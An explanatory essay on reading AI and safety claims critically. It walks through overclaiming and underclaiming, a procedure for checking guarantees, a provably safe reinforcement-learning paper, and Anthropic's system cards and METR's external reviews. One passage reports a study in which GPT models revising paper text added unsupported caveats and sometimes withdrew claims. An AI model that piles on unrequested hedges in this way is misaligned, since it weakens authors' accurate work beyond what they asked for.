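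| Utama and colleagues (2020) | Researchers "found" that models exploit biased patterns instead of understanding language better | The fact that this was an argument about what is possible, not an experiment on particular models |

The last two papers each cite the original, so two groups of specialists changed the argument independently, rather than each copying the paper before. Both did so within about a year of its publication, and no press office was involved.

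In 2015, He and colleagues reported that their classifier had surpassed human-level performance on ImageNet. Lipton and Steinhardt consider this claim properly qualified because it named the dataset. They contrast it with a later newspaper article that credited modern image classifiers with "surpassing human abilities" and with showing that more data makes for better decisions. The writer dropped the dataset and the task, and added a conclusion about decisions that no test of photograph labels could support.

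### The opposite mistake

The papers that misquoted Bender and Koller made language models sound worse than the original argument showed. Bowman calls this underclaiming and argues that researchers do it partly in reaction to hype. Underclaiming is often about someone else's work, unlike overclaiming, which is usually about the author's own.

An easy way to underclaim is to cite an old failure as a current one. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding text to reading passages could fool question-answering programs without fooling people. The best program they tested scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on two versions of this test. By 2019 a newer one scored 69 and 77, cutting the errors roughly in half. Researchers still went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman looked at ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference, and none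 covered a model released after the summer of 2019.

Gringras and Salahshoor found the same problem on a larger scale. The median paper in their collection tested models well behind the best available at the time, and the gap was growing. The size of the gap is uncertain because most of the papers don't give test dates. Among those that do, the median gap was only about a third as large. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study of a small, cheap model, with its reasoning mode off and no access to tools, that leads to the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The result may be correct, but a doctor who reads the headline learns nothing reliable about the systems now on sale.

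Bowman mainly worries that underclaiming backfires. A company that sees its system working every day has little reason to trust a researcher who says the system understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warning that it is biased. People who underestimate current systems will also prepare badly for more capable ones.

Critics of safety guarantees can also overclaim by dropping a condition from a result, just as authors do. None of the 16 bugs in verified distributed systems were in the verified protocols, so they don't prove that verification doesn't work. A test of 1,000 prompts with no failures allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%, but it doesn't show that the model fails 0.3% of the time. And a network that a verifier can't certify may still be robust.

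Adding caveats everywhere doesn't solve the problem either. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. Recent GPT versions added many qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported, and GPT-6-astra sometimes withdrew the original claims altogether. The models did neither when asked only to polish the text. An AI tool can therefore make a paper's claims weaker as well as stronger, depending on the model and the request.

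Two doctoral students checked some of these changes against the full papers. Most of GPT-6-astra's withdrawals were justified, because the paper had overstated a result or offered an untested explanation. The added qualifications were less useful. Of the 60 they checked, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

When Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications, AI reviewers' overall scores fell by 0.82 points out of 10, although part of the fall may reflect lost content. Four other doctoral students compared GPT-6-astra's heavily qualified paragraphs with ones that had only been polished. They found the qualified paragraphs harder to read and thought their authors seemed less certain.

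## A procedure for reading a paper that claims safety

Neither a bold abstract nor a timid one tells a reader how strong the result is. The following procedure gets from the wording to the result and back:

1. Copy out the headline claim, word for word, from the title, abstract and introduction.
2. Find the exact theorem, certificate or test behind it.
3. Fill in the six parts of the guarantee (system, property, situations, assumptions, certainty and evidence).
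4. Sort the assumptions into those a user can check, those that need an estimate and those taken on trust.
5. Put the paper's own numbers into its bound and compare the result with what would be true anyway. A vacuous bound does no better.
6. Check that the program in the experiments is the one in the theorem.
7. Count the independent units behind each percentage. These may be trained networks or prompt templates, not episodes or prompts.
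8. Look for a serious attempt to refute the claim, preferably by someone with a reason to want it to succeed.
9. Rewrite the headline at the strength that the evidence supports, and compare it with the original.

It helps to copy down the claim before reading anything else, because a reader who already knows its conditions can easily remember it as narrower than it was.

### A robot with a way back

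*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) is a good paper to practise on because it makes a strong claim and documents it well. Besides the claim in its title, it promises a layer that "strictly enforces the safety guarantees" in the abstract and reports "100% safety while exceeding the performance of all baselines" in the introduction.

They train simulated robots to follow paths that deliberately lead out of the permitted area, so a robot has to leave its path to stay safe. In one task a vehicle steers along a lane, and in the other a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flies a vertical loop under a ceiling. The method, PS2-RL, works as follows:

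1. Engineers find a small set of states, the base set, in which a simple controller provably keeps the robot safe forever. For a drone, these could be states close to steady hovering.
2. A neural network learns to bring the robot into the base set quickly, without breaking a limit on the way. Together with the simple controller, it forms the backup policy.
3. Another network learns the task itself and proposes an action at each step.
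4. Before the robot acts, a safety layer simulates the backup from the current state. It permits only actions that keep a safe backup available, and replaces any other action with the nearest permitted one.

Nobody has to verify the backup network. The protected set consists of the states from which the backup reaches the base set in time without breaking a limit. If the backup would fail from some state, the simulation shows this, and the state is outside the set.

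The theorem behind the title says that a robot that starts in the protected set stays within its limits at every control step, whatever the task network proposes. In six parts:

| Part | Answer for PS2-RL |
|---|---|
| System | The task network together with its backup and safety layer |
| Property | The vehicle stays within 1.8 m of the lane's centre and 60° of its direction; the drone stays at or below 3 m |
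| Situations | Every start in the protected set, and every later control step |
| Assumptions | Known deterministic dynamics, a certified base set, a start inside the protected set, exactly enforced constraints |
| Certainty | Always |
| Evidence | A proof, plus 10,000 simulated episodes per task |

The guarantee is as certain as a guarantee can be, and much more certain than a limit on average cost. The property is narrower than "safe" suggests, because the drone's only limit is the ceiling. It could hit the floor without violating the specification. In the tests, a drone trained with CPO was typically more than 10 metres off its path, yet 70% of its episodes counted as safe. Yun and colleagues also tested a version that added two walls, and PS2-RL again had no violations in 10,000 episodes.

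### Which assumptions would hold for a real drone

A user can check two of the assumptions. Standard control mathematics can certify the base set, and one simulation of the backup shows whether a given starting state is in the protected set. The learned backup recovered the drone from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for a hand-designed backup. Of the states near the ceiling, it recovered the drone from 69.3%. The theorem doesn't cover the states where the backup fails, though some of them may be unrecoverable under any policy.

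The assumption of known deterministic dynamics is much harder to meet outside a simulator. Krasowski and colleagues required a model whose predictions include everything the real system might do, and a crude model can meet that requirement. A deterministic model predicts only one outcome, so a disturbance it leaves out, such as a gust of wind, makes the prediction wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the drone is climbing at 4.5 metres per second, its speed at the start of the loop. Upside down at full thrust, it would slow at five times the acceleration of gravity and stop after 20.6 centimetres. The safety layer might therefore let it climb until it is 20.6 centimetres below the ceiling. If the motors deliver 10% less thrust than the model assumes, the drone needs 22.4 centimetres and breaks the limit by about two. (This ignores the time it takes to flip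 over.)

Yun and colleagues state the assumption that the dynamics are known and deterministic in their problem setup, and again as a limitation. They leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work. They argue, reasonably, that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics. In the abstract, they mention only that the method simulates the dynamics. A specialist could infer the assumption from that, but a newcomer probably couldn't.

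### Is the promise trivial?

The theorem guarantees zero violations, so there is no numerical bound to work out here. But a robot can achieve zero violations by ignoring its task. The path the vehicle is meant to follow swings 2.5 metres to either side of the middle of the lane. A vehicle that drove straight down the middle would never leave the lane, and its typical error would be about 1.77 metres. A perfect driver who followed the path as far as the 1.8-metre limit allowed would have an error of about 0.35 metres. A drone that hovered at the centre of its loop would be 1.5 metres from its target throughout.

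These are useful yardsticks for the published results. Path error is the root mean square distance from the path, sideways only in the vehicle's case:

| Method | Proof of safety | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: path error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | Yes | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | Yes | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
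| CBF-RL, an earlier method | Yes | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| MPS, an earlier method | Yes | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Heavy penalty for violations | No | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| CPO | No | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

CBF-RL kept the vehicle safe but followed the path barely better than driving straight would have. With the drone, both earlier methods did worse than hovering. PS2-RL did far better than driving straight with the vehicle and hovering with the drone, so its guarantee is not trivial. The drone comparison also supports the abstract's claim that earlier provably safe methods struggle with a robot this complicated (the drone's state has ten numbers).

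The results don't quite support "exceeding the performance of all baselines". On the vehicle task, MPS and the version with a hand-designed backup kept closer to the target speed than PS2-RL did. Another baseline had a slightly smaller path error, 0.52 metres, although it broke the limits in 70% of its episodes. In their results section, Yun and colleagues accurately claim that PS2-RL had the best sideways and heading accuracy among the methods that were 100% safe. They explain that the reward put less weight on speed.

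### What the program checks

The theorem assumes that the safety layer enforces its constraints at every instant of the simulated backup. A program can only check finitely many instants. Yun and colleagues report 110 constraints for the drone with one limit and 312 with three, which works out at 101 checkpoints along the backup. (Each limit needs one constraint per checkpoint, and there is one more for reaching the base set and eight for the controls.)

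The standard argument for checking only at intervals is that this is enough if the dynamics change gradually and the robot's controller acts often enough. What counts as "often enough" depends on the robot. Someone who needs the strict guarantee should look for a safety margin that covers whatever can happen between two checks. The solver that finds the nearest permitted action is also accurate only to within some tolerance.

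The results for MPS suggest that such details can matter. Yun and colleagues also class it as provably safe, but it broke the vehicle's limits in 2.2% of episodes, by up to 67 centimetres. They note that these violations occurred with a controller that acted at intervals.

The product also has to include the safety layer. When the researchers removed it after training the drone, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%. When they added it only after training, every episode was safe but tracking was 41–45% worse. With one limit, the drone's controller takes 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a powerful data-centre processor. A small on-board computer may take longer, which matters because the argument about intervals depends on speed.

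### Ten training runs, not 10,000 episodes

By the rule of three, 10,000 independent episodes without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. But these episodes came from only ten policies, each trained with a different random seed (the number that fixes a training run's random choices) and then tested for 1,000 episodes.

Episodes with the same policy tend to succeed or fail together. A method with a light penalty for violations kept the drone safe in 47.3% of episodes overall, but the confidence interval for a typical training run was 7.2% to 89.7%. Some of its policies must have been much safer than others.

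If we want to know how often a new training run would produce an unsafe policy, the sample size is therefore ten. None of the ten runs was unsafe, so the exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 26% for that rate. From the test results alone, we couldn't rule out that a quarter of all training runs produce an unsafe policy.

The PS2-RL theorem makes this statistic unnecessary wherever the theorem's assumptions hold. It covers any task network, trained or untrained, so an eleventh run would be as safe as the first ten, and quoting the 26% against the theorem would be overclaiming. The 26% does apply to the heavy-penalty method, which had an equally clean record with the vehicle but has no theorem. It is also relevant to PS2-RL for failures the theorem doesn't cover, such as a bug that appears only with certain learned backups.

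With the heavy-penalty method, the drone exceeded its ceiling in about 0.1% of episodes, by at most 4 millimetres. So the tests show little difference in safety between a proved method and an unproved one, and only the theorem supports the word "provably". The tests mainly show that PS2-RL gives up less performance.

The experiments are a decent but limited attempt to refute the guarantee. Both paths push the robot against its limits, which is a harder test than letting it drive freely. But the tests didn't include anyone trying to break the guarantee, for example by searching for a starting state from which the drone crosses the ceiling between two checkpoints, or by loading it with a little extra weight that the model doesn't include.

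A headline at the supported strength might be:

> In simulations with exactly known dynamics, robots with up to ten state variables stay within their stated limits whenever they start somewhere their backup can recover from and the safety layer checks the backup finely enough. They also follow their paths more closely than robots trained with two earlier methods of this kind.

This is still a good result. The title is a fair summary for specialists, who expect a provably safe method to need a model. The claim about all baselines is slightly overstated.

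### A risk threshold that a model did not cross

The same steps work on documents that contain no theorem, although more of the answers will be missing. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. The company judges that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold". A model crosses this threshold if it can functionally replace the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of novel chemical and biological weapons.

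The evidence consists of exercises with people, automated tests (one of them on designing RNA sequences) and the company's overall judgement of the results. The system and the evidence are easy to fill in. The certainty is harder because Anthropic holds the judgement "with some uncertainty", which is candid but isn't a probability. The property is hardest because "functionally replacing" an expert has no unit of measurement.

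In November, Anthropic published a card for the next version, Mythos 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's biology results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). No report from the expert exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports the view that the model can't replace the experts. But 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model.

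Mowshowitz agrees that the model stayed below the threshold, but asks how high the number would have had to be to cross it. Without an answer, a reader has no bound to compare the result with. At least some participants also worked in teams, whose members share their successes and failures, so the 16 participants amount to fewer than 16 independent trials, and possibly far fewer.

A threshold's definition can change between documents. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. An update may well be an improvement, but readers should compare the old and new definitions before comparing the reports' verdicts.

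Readers can also check whether a developer holds reassuring and worrying results to the same standard. In a test of how well models run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of the thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls this result inconclusive because the test seems to be saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons, but the objection about simulated people would apply equally to a low score, so a low score shouldn't count as strong evidence of safety either.

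### What the outside check consisted of

For automated AI research, Anthropic assesses the risk as low and adds that external testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "produced findings consistent with this assessment". The testing sounds like a serious attempt to refute the assessment, so its details are worth looking up.

METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on background knowledge from its earlier work and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, with ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. METR discloses all this at the top of the summary. The phrase "consistent with" is accurate, but a reader might assume more independent testing than took place.

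METR later had much deeper access, and its reviews are much closer to an attempt at refutation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a survey. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

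The public version of the August report gave the central estimate without the doubt expressed in the private version, which made the claim sound more certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the speed-up that AI gave Anthropic's research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

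Members of the public can't repeat that calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take most of the supporting evidence on trust.

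The September card's sentence on weapons could be rewritten as "After a series of exercises and automated tests, Anthropic's staff judge, without being certain, that Mythos 5.1 can't yet replace the rare experts." This is close to what the company wrote, so the original sentence isn't an overclaim. Shortening it to "tests show that the model can't help to develop new weapons" would make it one.

### Do checklists improve papers?

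Authors could do much of this work for their readers, and several fields have introduced checklists to make them do it. The best evidence that checklists help comes from medicine. A 2012 review by Turner and colleagues compared trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials, with trials in journals that didn't. Trials in the endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 items more completely, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. Journals that endorse guidelines may also be more careful in other ways.

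A separate list for abstracts appeared in 2008. In *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts in high impact medical journals* (2012), Hopewell and colleagues examined 955 abstracts from five leading journals before and after the list was published. In the two journals whose editors enforced the list, the average abstract immediately included 1.5 more of the nine items studied. Nearly two years later it included 5.4 of them, 53% more than the earlier trend predicted. The other three journals showed no such improvement, including one that recommended the list to authors without enforcing it.

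So enforcement seems to matter more than having a list. Even with enforcement, the average abstract left out more than a third of the items. The study also measured only whether information was present, and an abstract can include all nine items and still overstate its conclusions.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, requires authors to assess their own papers using a checklist. They must state whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope, and whether each theoretical result comes with its full set of assumptions. The best-known figure concerns an earlier checklist about reproducibility. Pineau and colleagues reported that the share of accepted papers with published code rose from under half to nearly three quarters when the conference introduced that checklist in 2019. But the conference also began encouraging authors to submit code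 at the same time, so the rise can't be attributed to the checklist alone. It is also much easier to check whether code has been published than whether a claim is too strong.

In 2024, 19 researchers published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning. No trial seems to have tested whether it improves papers.

Evaluators of AI models have begun to use checklists too. In 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR about its model GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* says the answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. This is METR's own opinion, and it concerns a single model.

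Nobody has tested whether the nine steps above help readers, either. The medical evidence gives some reason to think a list works better when someone other than the author insists on the answers, as a reader or reviewer can.

### When a narrow guarantee is enough

Someone who follows these steps will find a gap in nearly every paper, and could easily end up dismissing all of them. They can guard against this by writing down what the application needs in the same six parts, then comparing it with the guarantee part by part. A gap matters only if the guarantee doesn't cover something the application needs.

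Suppose a company wants to fly a drone inside a warehouse with a ceiling at 3 metres. The load is always the same, and the engineers can check each flight's starting point in advance. There is no wind, so the guarantee doesn't have to cover it. The engineers could set the ceiling in the software to 2.8 metres. In the earlier calculation, 10% less thrust than expected made the drone overshoot by about 2 centimetres. Even at half the expected thrust, it would overshoot by about 14 centimetres and stay below the real ceiling. The theorem doesn't cover this margin, so the engineers would have to justify it by testing the actual drone. They would also need to add the floor and the shelves to the specification.

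The judgement about Mythos 5.1 supported Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. That decision depended on whether the new model was so much more capable that those safeguards were no longer enough. A rough answer to that question may be sufficient, though it wouldn't justify removing the safeguards.

Before calling a claim an overclaim, a reader should also check whether the missing condition appears elsewhere in the abstract or introduction, and whether the intended readers would take it for granted. The reader should then compare the guarantee with the realistic alternative. An engineer who rejects PS2-RL because its model is imperfect may well end up using a controller tuned in the same simulator, with no guarantee.
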